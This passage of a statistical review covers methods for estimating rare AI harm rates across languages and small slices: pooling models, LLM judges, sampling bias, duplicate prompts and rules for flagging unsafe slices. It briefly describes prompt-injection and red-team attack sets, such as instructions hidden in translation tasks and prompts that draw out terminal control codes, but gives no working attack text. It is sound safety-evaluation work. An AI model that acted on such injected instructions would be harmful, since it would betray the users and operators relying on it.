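The other study by Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 language model responses from 1 to 100. They treated it as the traffic of one service that sends each conversation to one of 21 models. The slices were the 63 combinations of model and conversation type. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per slice, many more than in the benchmark study.

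The judge was a small language model, gpt-5-nano, which predicted each user's rating. Scoring the whole dataset cost about six dollars. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the slice averages. Some versions also used three "content" covariates: the response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives.

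The next table shows the root-mean-square error in rating points, weighting each slice by its share of traffic. The direct estimate's error was 2.51.

| Estimator | Judge only | Judge and content covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned regression estimate, no pooling | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Smoothing with the taxonomy | 1.94 | 1.72 |

The best version reduced the error by 39%, to less than the 1.68-point error of direct estimates made with twice as many ratings. Precision improved most in the sparsest quarter of slices, which also had the lowest satisfaction. The average width of their 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7.

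The taxonomy reduced the error when the judge was the only auxiliary variable, but increased it once the content covariates were added. Because an evaluator could not have known this in advance, Kawano and colleagues also developed a cross-validation score for choosing between estimators.

Much of the gain may have come from one unusual covariate, whether the user chose the response. Users rated the responses they chose 82 on average and the others 54, while the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The user's choice therefore contained a lot of information about satisfaction that the judge's scores did not. The study does not report how much each content covariate contributed, and harm evaluations rarely have a signal this close to the outcome. The PRISM results also don't test the finding about plain pooling, because the study included no version without covariates.

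### Better targets and better-calibrated judges

A test on different data supports the conclusion that the shrinkage target matters. In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) also start with a tuned estimate for each slice, but pull it directly towards the slice's average predicted score. They choose how far to pull it by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total squared error. They prove that, as the number of slices grows, the method does at least as well on average as either the tuned estimates or the average predictions.

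They applied it to ratings in groups of Amazon product reviews, using one off-the-shelf language model and another they had fine-tuned for the task. All figures are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimator | Untrained predictor | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Average prediction alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| Tuned estimate | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Tuned estimate, pulled towards the overall average | 9.3 | 6.3 |
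| Tuned estimate, pulled towards the slice's average prediction | 8.5 | 3.3 |

With the trained predictor, pulling the estimates towards the overall average reduced the error by almost nothing, as in the phi-4 study, while pulling them towards the predictions nearly halved it. With the untrained predictor, pulling them towards the overall average also helped. Even with the trained predictor, the pooled estimate was further from the truth than the direct estimate for about one slice in five.

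Li and Ignatiadis's method relies more on the predictor's calibration than prediction-powered smoothing does. If a judge reports twice the true harm rate in every language, the Fay–Herriot regression can correct for this by halving the judge's averages. Li and Ignatiadis use the averages as they are, so their method would shrink less and lose much of the benefit.

Evaluators can also pool what they learn about the judge without pooling the slice rates. Emmenegger and colleagues asked whether language models answer election questions differently when users state their race or political party. Each of their 72 slices compared two versions of the prompt on one model. In each slice, people rated the similarity of 40 of the 186 pairs of answers, with five ratings per pair. This took 5,760 participants in all.

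For each slice, the method uses the human ratings from the other 71 slices to learn how the judge's scores correspond to human ratings. It then converts the slice's judge scores accordingly and corrects the result with the slice's own human ratings, as in the difference estimator. If the judge behaves differently in one slice, the correction prevents systematic bias there, but the intervals become wider.

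The conversion can improve on a tuned estimate only if it is nonlinear. Adding a constant to every score changes both averages in the correction equally, so it cancels out, and λ adjusts to offset multiplication by a constant. A nonlinear conversion can help if, for example, human raters see no difference between responses that the judge scores at 0.7 and at 0.9. If the judge only answers yes or no, its score takes two values, and any conversion of two values is linear. Recalibration then can't improve on tuning, so the theorem implies that harm evaluators who want this benefit need judges that give graded scores.

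Emmenegger and colleagues tested their method's accuracy by treating one language model's ratings as the truth and using a weaker model as the judge. Their method had the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals of the methods they compared. Tuning λ separately within each small slice made the intervals too narrow, because the same few ratings determined both λ and the estimate of the remaining noise. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and hardly affected the error once the scores were well calibrated. With real human ratings, the method again gave narrower intervals, but they could not check accuracy or coverage because not every pair had a human rating. Kawano and colleagues avoid much of the tuning problem by estimating a single λ from all slices together.

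### What changes when the outcome is a rare harm

These studies mostly measured accuracy, satisfaction or similarity, which are far easier to estimate from a small sample than a 2% harm rate. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more valuable for rare outcomes, but they did not test this.

A judge helps less when harms are rare. Suppose 2.4% of responses are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It grades about 95% of responses correctly, but most of its flags are false alarms, and its correlation with the true grades is only 0.46. Tuned estimation would reduce the sampling variance by 21%, whereas fixing λ at 1 would more than double it. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the tuned reduction to 52%, while catching every harmful response with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would raise it only to 31%. To reduce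 variance, evaluators should therefore prioritize reducing false alarms.

The estimates can also fail when counts are low. Suppose none of the 25 graded responses in language H was graded harmful, and the judge flags 2% of all responses in that language. If the judge flags one of the 25, the difference estimate is 0% + (2% − 4%) = −2%. If it flags none of them, the estimate is 2%, but the estimated sampling variance is zero because the grades and the judge's scores agree perfectly in the sample. A Fay–Herriot model would then treat the 2% as exact.

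The phi-4 study largely avoided this problem. Kawano and colleagues dropped one task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly, and in each repetition they excluded from scoring any slice whose sampled grades were all the same. This removed an average of 0.6 slices out of 34. With 27 graded responses per slice and a true harm rate of 2.4%, about half the slices would have no harmful responses, and the same rule would exclude them. The study's good coverage is therefore weak evidence of how good coverage would be for slices with no observed harms.

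Plain pooling, however, could help more with harm rates than it did with phi-4's accuracy, because direct estimates of rare harms are so noisy. In the earlier example of ten invented languages, pooling cut the average squared error by about a quarter. It would cut it by about half if the between-slice variance were 0.0006 instead of 0.002.

Good covariates may be harder to find for harm. The most useful score in the phi-4 study required thousands of earlier models' results on the same questions. The equivalent for harm would be the share of earlier models that responded harmfully to each prompt, but few evaluators have such records for new or confidential prompts. Pinterest uses a simpler method to measure rare policy violations on its platform. According to Kawano and colleagues, its analysts take larger samples and combine several weeks of data.

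The pooling methods in these studies use normal slice effects, a penalised regression or a single shrinkage parameter, and none uses a Dirichlet process. The studies therefore can't show whether its extra flexibility would have improved the estimates. The GAIA results are the most promising case for trying a Dirichlet process, because many tasks had success rates near 0% or 100% and few were in between. But those rates were for individual tasks, and harm rates averaged over a whole language may not fall into such distinct groups.

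## How sampling, repeated prompts and graders can invalidate pooling

The studies of benchmarks and user traffic drew their samples at random and mostly took the recorded grades as correct. Safety data often come from user complaints or attack prompts. They also often include several responses per prompt, graded only by an automated judge. The Fay–Herriot model assumes that each direct estimate is unbiased and that its error is independent of the errors in other slices. When these assumptions fail, pooling can make the estimates more stable but leave them wrong.

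### Flagged conversations and red-team prompts

In a deployed system, human graders often see only the conversations that a user complained about or a filter flagged. Suppose two languages both have a true harm rate of 2%, but harmful conversations are ten times as likely as harmless ones to reach the graders in the first language and three times as likely in the second. The graders would then find harm in 17% of the conversations they see in the first language and 6% in the second. A pooling model would treat this difference in reporting habits as a real difference in safety. Grading more flagged conversations would make the problem worse, because the model gives more weight to larger samples.

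Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of such selection on PRISM, where users had rated every response. They sampled users' preferred responses at 0.54 times the rate of the rejected ones, then analysed the ratings as if the sample were random. Their estimates of satisfaction were too low, with a bias about as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

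Their sampling settings imply that chosen responses made up about 39% of the dataset but only 26% of the sample. Users rated chosen responses nearly 28 points higher on average, so the sample average is about 3.7 points too low. A larger sample with the same mix has the same bias but narrower intervals. The direct estimate's usual error is 2.5 points with 10% of the ratings and 1.7 points with 20%, so adding a bias of 3.7 points would reduce coverage to roughly 68% and 41%, respectively.

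The difference estimator would remove only about 0.7 of the 3.7 points, because the automated judge's scores barely distinguished chosen from rejected responses.

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, review a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ_y.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ_y is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's outcome and whether it is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. Without random sampling, the sample is only as accurate as a random sample of about f/((1 − f)ρ²) units. With ρ = 0.005, a sample of 3 million people from a population of 300 million is only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In the PRISM experiment, ρ was about 0.029 for a 5% sample, so some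 3,400 ratings were only as accurate as about 63 randomly sampled ones.

Analysts can try to correct the bias by weighting each unit by the inverse of its estimated chance of selection. In PRISM, weighting each chosen response by 1/0.54 would work because nothing else affected selection. Analysts can also model the outcome from recorded characteristics and predict it for the whole population. Both methods fail if selection depends on something unrecorded that affects harm, such as how upset the user was. Analysts cannot tell from the graded data alone whether it does.

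Testers write red-team prompts to provoke failures. These prompts have no known probability of being selected from ordinary traffic, so no weighting can turn their success rate into the harm rate of normal use. Evaluators can still report the success rate if they label it as applying only to the prompt list.

Flag rates and red-team results are still useful as covariates in the linking model, as long as the direct estimates come from random samples. Survey statisticians use satellite images and mobility data this way.

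### Oversampling risky content at Pinterest

A random sample contains few harmful responses when harms are rare. Evaluators can sample more of the risky conversations if they record each conversation's chance of selection.

Suppose a language has 10,000 conversations, and a filter gives 1,000 of them a high risk score. Evaluators grade 100 random conversations from each risk group and find 15 harmful ones in the high-risk group and one in the low-risk group. The raw rate is 8%. But each high-risk conversation in the sample represents 10 conversations, and each low-risk one represents 90, so the estimated harm rate is

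(15 × 10 + 1 × 90)/10,000 = 2.4%.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each label by the inverse of the item's selection probability. The risk score is never used as a label, and a small added constant ensures that low-scoring items can still be sampled.

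In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample to between 6 and 11 times the share from sampling by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the intervals widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the intervals. Raising it to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few items then had very large weights. The example above has a mild form of this problem, since the one harmful low-risk conversation accounts for more than a third of the estimate.

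Pinterest uses one daily sample to estimate rates for every country and every part of the site. It does not pool these segments, but its samples typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy each day. An evaluator with far fewer labels could fit a Fay–Herriot model to the weighted estimates and their variances.

### Repeated responses and near-duplicate prompts

Evaluators often run each prompt several times. If each prompt has k responses and the correlation between the grades of two responses to the same prompt is c, then n responses are worth about

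n/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. Suppose language J's 20 responses came from four prompts with five responses each, and c is 0.5. They would be worth about 6.7 independent responses, and a single bad prompt could account for all three harmful ones. The sampling variance triples, the weight on J's own data falls from 0.63 to 0.36, and its pooled estimate drops from 10.5% to 7.3%. Ignoring the repetition in every language would also inflate the estimated between-slice variance, because the model would mistake the extra noise for real differences.

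Different prompts can also be near-copies of one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found groups of similar prompts in every benchmark they examined, including the HarmBench safety benchmark. They tested a correction on four sets of attacks from the security scanner Garak, each with 36 to 64 prompts. In one set, instructions are hidden inside a translation task. Another is designed to make the model produce control codes that can disrupt a terminal. Two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times.

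The method works as follows:

1. Convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together.
2. Draw a number of groups from a broad prior, and merge the most similar prompts until that many groups remain.
3. Assume that every prompt in a group has the same probability of a successful attack, and estimate that probability from the group's results.
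4. Repeat this for many different numbers of groups, giving more weight to groupings that make the observed results more probable.

The overall success rate is the average across groups, weighting each group equally. As in a Dirichlet process mixture, the number of groups is unknown. But here the wording of the prompts determines which prompts belong together, and the results affect only the number of groups.

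Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Correcting for this reduced the mean absolute error of predictions for held-out data by 4% to 73%. It also narrowed the gap between the models on the control-code attacks. The plain average success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, while the corrected rates were 26% and 24%. When people grouped the prompts by hand, the rates were 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia, which made Pythia appear more vulnerable.

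These results show that similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but not that the corrected overall rates are closer to the truth, because those rates estimate a different quantity. Counting each group once gives an attack with 20 phrasings the same weight as an attack with one. The main version's intervals were narrower than those of the plain average in all eight comparisons, although allowing for dependence would normally widen them. The model treats the groups as fixed, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty about which attacks the benchmark included. To generalise to new attacks, evaluators would need to treat the groups as a sample, for example with a random effect for each group.

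### One prompt set in many languages

Multilingual tests usually translate the same prompts into every language. If the set happens to contain an unusually effective attack, that attack raises the measured harm rate in every language at once. The basic Fay–Herriot model assumes that the languages don't share sampling errors like this.

Suppose there are m languages with equal sampling variance d, and the correlation between the sampling errors of any two is c. Two of the model's calculations then go wrong:

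- The direct estimates vary around their own average with variance σ² + (1 − c)d. Subtracting all of d therefore underestimates σ² by cd, and the model pools too much.
- The sampling errors no longer cancel out in the centre. Their average has variance d(c + (1 − c)/m), whereas the model assumes d/m.

With ten languages, 25 responses in each and c = 0.5, the centre's sampling variance is 5.5 times what the model assumes. The estimate of σ² is too low by about 0.0005, so a true value of 0.0006 would be estimated at about 0.0001, and the model would pool almost completely.

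Sharing prompts makes comparisons between languages more precise because the shared errors cancel. The variance of the difference between two languages falls from 2d to 2d(1 − c). In the tests that Vij and colleagues report, the Korean team compared prompt-injection attacks in Korean and English. In 127 cases, an attack succeeded in only one of the two languages because the responses really differed. The attack succeeded in Korean in 98 of those cases and in English in 29. If the cases were independent and the languages equally vulnerable, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a million.

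A model can keep this advantage by including an effect for each prompt. For language i and prompt j, the probability of harm becomes

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + vᵢ + uⱼ,

where uⱼ is the prompt's effect in every language. If some prompts are dangerous only in certain languages, the model also needs an effect for each combination of language and prompt. Evaluators who prefer the Fay–Herriot model can estimate the correlations between languages from the prompt-level results and use them in place of the independence assumption.

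### Judges that miss more harms in some languages

In the same government tests, human annotators checked an automated judge in all ten languages. They found 85% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 74% of the other's, so failures were much more common than in the invented data. The judge disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The disagreement rate was 5% or less in the other four languages.

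These percentages are not rates of missed harm. They apparently include disagreements about whether a response counted as a refusal, because the French team found only 3% disagreement on whether responses were acceptable. The Japanese team published the full breakdown for 400 responses from each model:

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human annotators | 81 | 30 |
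| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Flagged by the judge but acceptable to annotators | 0 | 0 |

The judge therefore missed about half of one model's unacceptable responses and nearly two-thirds of the other's. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them and may partly explain why they never overruled a flag.

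If a judge catches a share r of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true harm rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses in both of these languages:

| Language | True harm rate | Share of harms the judge catches | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 90% | 4.6% |
| Q | 8% | 50% | 4.9% |

Language Q's true harm rate is twice language P's, but their measured rates are almost equal, so a pooling model would move the two estimates even closer together. Labelling more responses with the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

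When r and f are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

For Q this gives 8%. But evaluators have to estimate r separately in each language, which takes many harmful responses. In the Japanese data for Model 2, the judge caught 11 of 30 harmful responses, and the 95% Wilson interval for r runs from 22% to 55%. If the judge flagged 2.75% of new responses, as it did here, the corrected harm rate could be between 5% and 13%, even assuming no false alarms.

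False alarms can matter more than misses when harms are very rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false. Pinterest estimates its labeller's error rates from a random subset of the daily sample, because the labeller's error rates on a convenient set of test cases could differ from those on real traffic.

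It is safer to have people grade a random sample in every language and to use the judge's scores only as an auxiliary variable. Prediction-powered smoothing does this, so the judge's errors do not bias its direct estimates.

Even this relies on human graders applying the same standard everywhere. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, ten annotators judged each sampled item. Individual annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall but only 72.6% on model responses. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.63 between its judge and human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the government tests, the four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. French and English annotators also reached different verdicts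 on responses with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable.

Having bilingual graders mark some responses from several languages would help separate differences between graders from differences between languages. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians treat disagreement between graders as measurement error and include it in the estimate's uncertainty.

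### When the least-tested languages are the least safe

Partial pooling also assumes that a slice's random effect is unrelated to its sample size, which may be false for languages. Suppose the well-tested languages have a harm rate of 2%, while those with only 25 graded responses have a rate of 6%. With a centre of 2% and a between-slice variance of 0.0006, the pooled estimates for the sparsely tested languages would average 3.5%. Adding more of these languages would not remove the bias unless they moved the centre, because the model pulls each estimate in the same direction. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that partial pooling alone does not correct for confounding or a wrong model.

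Evaluators can check for this by comparing the combined harm rate of the small slices with that of the large ones. In the invented data, the five languages with the fewest responses have a combined harm rate of 5.1%, compared with 2.0% for the other five. Languages I and J account for the whole difference, so ten languages are too few to show whether size itself predicts harm. With more languages, the linking model could include sample size as a covariate, so small languages would shrink towards a rate typical of their size.

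### Differences in what users ask for

A higher harm rate in one language may come from a different mix of requests, as with the covariate shift described earlier. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of medical requests and 1% of other requests in every language. If medical requests make up 10% of the traffic in one language and 40% in another, the harm rates are 1.9% and 4.6%.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make a similar argument about models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. When groups' data differ, even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across them. They therefore consider equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness and recommend adding comparisons that control for the differences between groups.

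For harm rates, one such comparison weights the requests in each language to the same mix. If the language with more medical requests is weighted to match the other, its rate falls from 4.6% to 1.9%. Both figures are correct. The 4.6% is the rate that users of that language experience, while the 1.9% shows that the model handles the same type of request equally safely in both languages. Evaluators have to decide which rate they want before pooling, because partial pooling can stabilize either one.

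If a difference remains after weighting, the model may behave differently in the two languages, or the requests may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Pfohl and colleagues also show that when data selection is biased, neither the plain comparison nor the controlled one is reliable without explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

Using the same prompts in every language avoids differences in topic, but translation can still change the request. In the government tests, an English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. The Cantonese annotator, who applied Canadian law, noted that some prompts about T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested for copyright violations because the copyright had expired in Canada.

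Models do not always respond in the language of the prompt either. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the responses were in English, so the "Japanese" rate partly measures the model's behavior in English. Many Telugu responses counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. A low harm rate in Telugu may therefore mean that the model did not understand the request, and the rate could rise as the model's Telugu improves.

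## Choosing a model from one sample and flagging dangerous slices

Researchers in the benchmark studies could tell which estimator was most accurate because they had every grade. An evaluator with a single graded sample has no true rates to compare against, and the estimates of language J's harm rate from the models described so far range from 5% to 13%. The evaluator has to use the same 20 responses both to choose a model and to decide whether J needs attention.

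### Why ordinary cross-validation misstates the error

Cross-validation hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and compares the model's estimates with the hidden part. An evaluator could hide whole slices or some of the responses in every slice.

Hiding whole slices tests the wrong task, because the model has to estimate J's rate from the other languages alone, whereas in practice it would also use J's data. The test therefore penalises models that make good use of a slice's own data and hardly affects models that pool almost completely. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces. They compared a standard model with one whose prior forced the provinces' rates close together. Hiding one province at a time favoured the over-pooled model in all 50 surveys, although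 its true error was larger.

Hiding responses keeps every slice in the model, but the hidden responses give a very noisy rate. For example, a language might have a true harm rate of 2.4% and 25 graded responses, split into five folds of five. The harm rate in a single fold would then have a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so even a perfect estimate would appear wrong by about that much.

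Two common shortcuts also fail. Comparing pooled estimates with direct estimates from the same sample favours models that copy the sample's noise. Information criteria, which score a model's fit and subtract a penalty for complexity, can't compare a Fay–Herriot model of rates with a beta-binomial model of counts because their likelihoods aren't comparable.

### Correcting the score

Write zₖ for the direct estimate from fold k, and θ̂₋ₖ for the estimate fitted without that fold. The naive score is the average of (θ̂₋ₖ − zₖ)² over the folds. Both terms contain errors, so the score's expected value is

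true mean squared error + Var(zₖ) − 2Cov(zₖ, θ̂₋ₖ).

Dong and Li estimate part of this bias from the differences between folds. They subtract the variance of the held-out estimates across folds and add twice the covariance between the held-out and fitted estimates.

Some bias remains because all the folds come from one sample. If J's 20 responses happen to include too many harmful ones, the folds all centre on a rate that is too high, and the differences between them contain no information about this shared error. The remaining bias is approximately

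d − 2Cov(z, θ̂),

where z and θ̂ are the direct and model estimates from the full sample, and d is the sampling variance of z. Kawano and colleagues subtract this as well, which gives the debiased score:

fold-corrected score − d + 2Cov(z, θ̂).

The covariance is d for the direct estimate and zero for a prediction that uses none of the grades. For a Fay–Herriot estimate, it is the posterior variance, about wd for a slice with shrinkage weight w.

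The next table shows the average scores, as multiples of d, in a simple case with five folds. In this case, sampling is random from a large population, the prediction is fixed in advance, and the between-slice variance equals d.

| Estimate | Naive score | After the fold correction | After debiasing (equals the true error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 6.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Even mix of the two | 5.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
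| Prediction alone | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The naive score ranks the three estimates correctly but adds 5d to each. With only the fold correction, the direct estimate ranks first even though it is the least accurate, because the remaining bias gives better scores to estimates that follow the sample closely.

Dong and Li guard against this by calculating how large the remaining bias could be. If two models' scores differ by less than

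2√(2 × Var(direct) × (Var(model 1) + Var(model 2))),

they call the comparison inconclusive. This bound exceeds every difference in the table's middle column. In their simulations it was small enough to rule out the over-pooled model every time. It never separated a Fay–Herriot model from a beta-binomial model, whose true errors were close.

### How well the debiased score works

Kawano and colleagues tested the debiased score on the PRISM satisfaction ratings, with 100 samples and seven candidate estimators. They also split the same number of ratings into two independent samples, one for fitting and one for validation. The last column gives the ratio of each procedure's reported error to the chosen estimator's true error.

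| Procedure | True error of the chosen estimator | Rank correlation with the true ordering | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 points | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 points | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| 50/50 split | 1.56 points | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| 80/20 split | 1.68 points | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Naive cross-validation chose estimators as good as those chosen with debiasing, as expected from the simple case above. Debiasing is still needed to learn how accurate the chosen estimates are, and so whether the sample was large enough. Dong and Li's bound was too cautious to be useful here because it left every pair of candidates undecided.

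The ratio of 1.07 is an average, and a single sample can be further off. In the one sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, the selected estimator's error was 1.09 points according to the debiased score, while its true error averaged 1.53 points over the 100 samples. The score still ranked all seven candidates correctly.

The score also depends on how the evaluator weights the slices. Weighting by traffic suits an overall assessment of a service, but language J accounts for only 1.6% of the responses in the invented data, so a model could estimate J badly and still get the best score. Equal weights are safer when small slices matter. With either weighting, the score measures squared error, not how often a model flags the right languages.

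### Mixture priors and rare counts

None of the seven candidates was nonparametric. In principle the score can accommodate a mixture prior, because the link between covariance and posterior variance does not depend on the prior's shape. Suppose z has a normal sampling error with known variance d, and let ℓ(z) be the logarithm of the density of z under the model. Tweedie's formula and its companion for the variance then give

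posterior mean = z + dℓ′(z)

posterior variance = d + d²ℓ″(z).

Differentiating the posterior mean with respect to z gives 1 + dℓ″(z), which is the posterior variance divided by d. When the error is normal, the covariance between z and a smooth function of z equals d times the function's average slope. The covariance between z and the posterior mean therefore equals the average posterior variance. The prior affects ℓ, but no step requires the prior to be normal, so the result holds for a fixed mixture of groups. The slope formula also holds for priors that average over unknown parameters, such as a Dirichlet process mixture.

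It is also less safe to assume under a mixture that leaving out one fold hardly changes the estimate on average. Suppose the prior has two groups, with harm rates of 2% and 13%, and a slice with J's sampling variance, d, is equally likely to belong to either. Its posterior variance is 0.0030, about 2.5 times d, so the pooled estimate moves about 2.5 points for every point that the direct estimate moves. Under a single normal curve with known settings, it never moves more than one point. Removing four of 20 responses could shift such a slice from one group to the other.

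Rare harms cause a more basic problem. All of H's responses were harmless, so the rate in every fold and the estimated sampling variance are both zero. H's score is then the square of the model's estimated rate, so an estimate of 0% scores best. Using the smoothed variance from the earlier Fay–Herriot example would put the error of H's direct estimate at 3.1 points instead of zero. Dropping slices like H, as in the phi-4 study, would leave many small slices unscored. Nobody has shown that the score chooses well between models of counts this low.

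### Validating with only a table of rates

Sometimes the evaluator has only published rates and standard errors, with no individual responses to divide into folds. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, study a way to split each direct estimate z into two independent parts:

1. Choose a training fraction ε between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a training part at random from a normal distribution with mean εz and variance ε(1 − ε)d.
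3. Subtract it from z to get the test part.
4. Divide the two parts by ε and 1 − ε. Each is now an unbiased estimate of the slice's rate, with variances d/ε and d/(1 − ε).
5. Fit the model to the training estimates, average the squared distances to the test estimates, and subtract the average of d/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.6, thinning J's estimate is like splitting its 20 responses into 12 for training and eight for testing.

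The result is an unbiased estimate of the error with the reduced training data, which is larger than the error with all the data. For a Fay–Herriot model with known settings, the gap is

((1 − ε)/ε) × w(ε) × w × d,

where w(ε) is the shrinkage weight after thinning. For J this adds about a third to the mean squared error. A model that ignores J's data has no such gap, so a small training fraction makes heavily pooled models look better than they are. A large fraction leaves too little for testing and makes the score erratic. Kawano and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.5 and 0.7.

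Thinning requires normal errors and known variances, and harm counts in small slices meet neither condition. If the stated variance is too small, the two parts share some noise, which favours models that follow the direct estimates. For H, whose estimated variance is zero, both parts would be zero. An evaluator who has the individual grades should split the responses instead.

### Checking predictions and changing the prior

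A predictive check tests whether data simulated from a model resemble the real data. The normal linking model, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, fails because a quarter of the harm rates it generates are negative.

The beta-binomial models need a more specific check of whether they reproduce the high rates in the data. Two of the ten languages had direct rates of at least 12.5%. With a prior mean of 3%, about one in eight simulated datasets has two or more such languages when the prior strength is 14, but fewer than one in 200 does when it is 100. Yet the observed counts as a whole were nine times as probable at a strength of 100, because it fits the other eight languages better. An evaluator looking for dangerous languages should give more weight to the check on high rates, because the decision depends on them.

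For a Dirichlet process mixture, the main sensitivity check is to refit the model under several priors on the concentration parameter α. The next table uses the earlier simplified clustering example, where A to H are in one cluster and I is in another before the software assigns J.

| α | Probability that J forms its own cluster | J's estimated rate | Probability that J's rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
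| 0.1 | 3% | 9.2% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 23% | 9.3% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 60% | 9.7% | 0.45 |

The clusters change a great deal and J's estimate changes very little, as in Lee's simulations and school data.

Lee recommends choosing at least one alternative prior before fitting the model and recording any changes made after seeing the results. If the number of clusters matters, the report should give its range across the priors and the probability that there is only one cluster.

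### From a harm rate to a flag

After fitting a model, an evaluator may have to decide which languages need further testing or extra safeguards. They can use the exceedance probability, which is the posterior probability that a slice's true harm rate is above a chosen threshold, such as 10%. This is more useful than a pooled estimate alone, which leaves out the uncertainty.

How high that probability must be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Austin (2008), in *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, works this out for hospitals with high death rates. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed danger costs k, and P is the exceedance probability. Flagging a slice has an expected cost of 1 − P, and not flagging it has an expected cost of kP. Flagging is cheaper when

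P > 1/(k + 1).

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off for P is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.2, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.1. The rule is the same whatever the distribution of the random effects, but P can depend heavily on that distribution.

| Model | J's estimated rate | Probability that J exceeds 10% | Flag at 0.5 | Flag at 0.2 | Flag at 0.1 |
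|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beta prior, strength 14 | 10.1% | 0.44 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One beta prior, strength 50 | 6.4% | 0.12 | No | No | Yes |
| One beta prior, strength 100 | 5.0% | 0.02 | No | No | No |
| Simplified clustering model, α = 1 | 9.3% | 0.46 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two groups with fixed rates | 11.9% | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same three harmful responses in 20 can therefore lead to opposite decisions. The probability of 0.90 is the least trustworthy because the two-group model assumes the high rate is known to be 13%. Under that assumption, every language in the high group is certain to exceed a threshold of 10%, and none would exceed 14%. The clustering model estimates the high rate from the data and gives a probability roughly half as large.

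The penalty for a mistake may also depend on how far the slice's true rate is from the threshold. If the penalty is the same for both kinds of mistake and grows in proportion to that distance, Austin's rule is to flag a slice when its posterior mean is above the threshold. Under the beta prior with a strength of 14, J's mean is just above 10%, so this rule would flag J although its exceedance probability is below one half. In Austin's data on 19,757 heart-attack patients at 163 Ontario hospitals, the choice between fixed and growing penalties mattered less than the ratio of the penalties for the two kinds of mistake.

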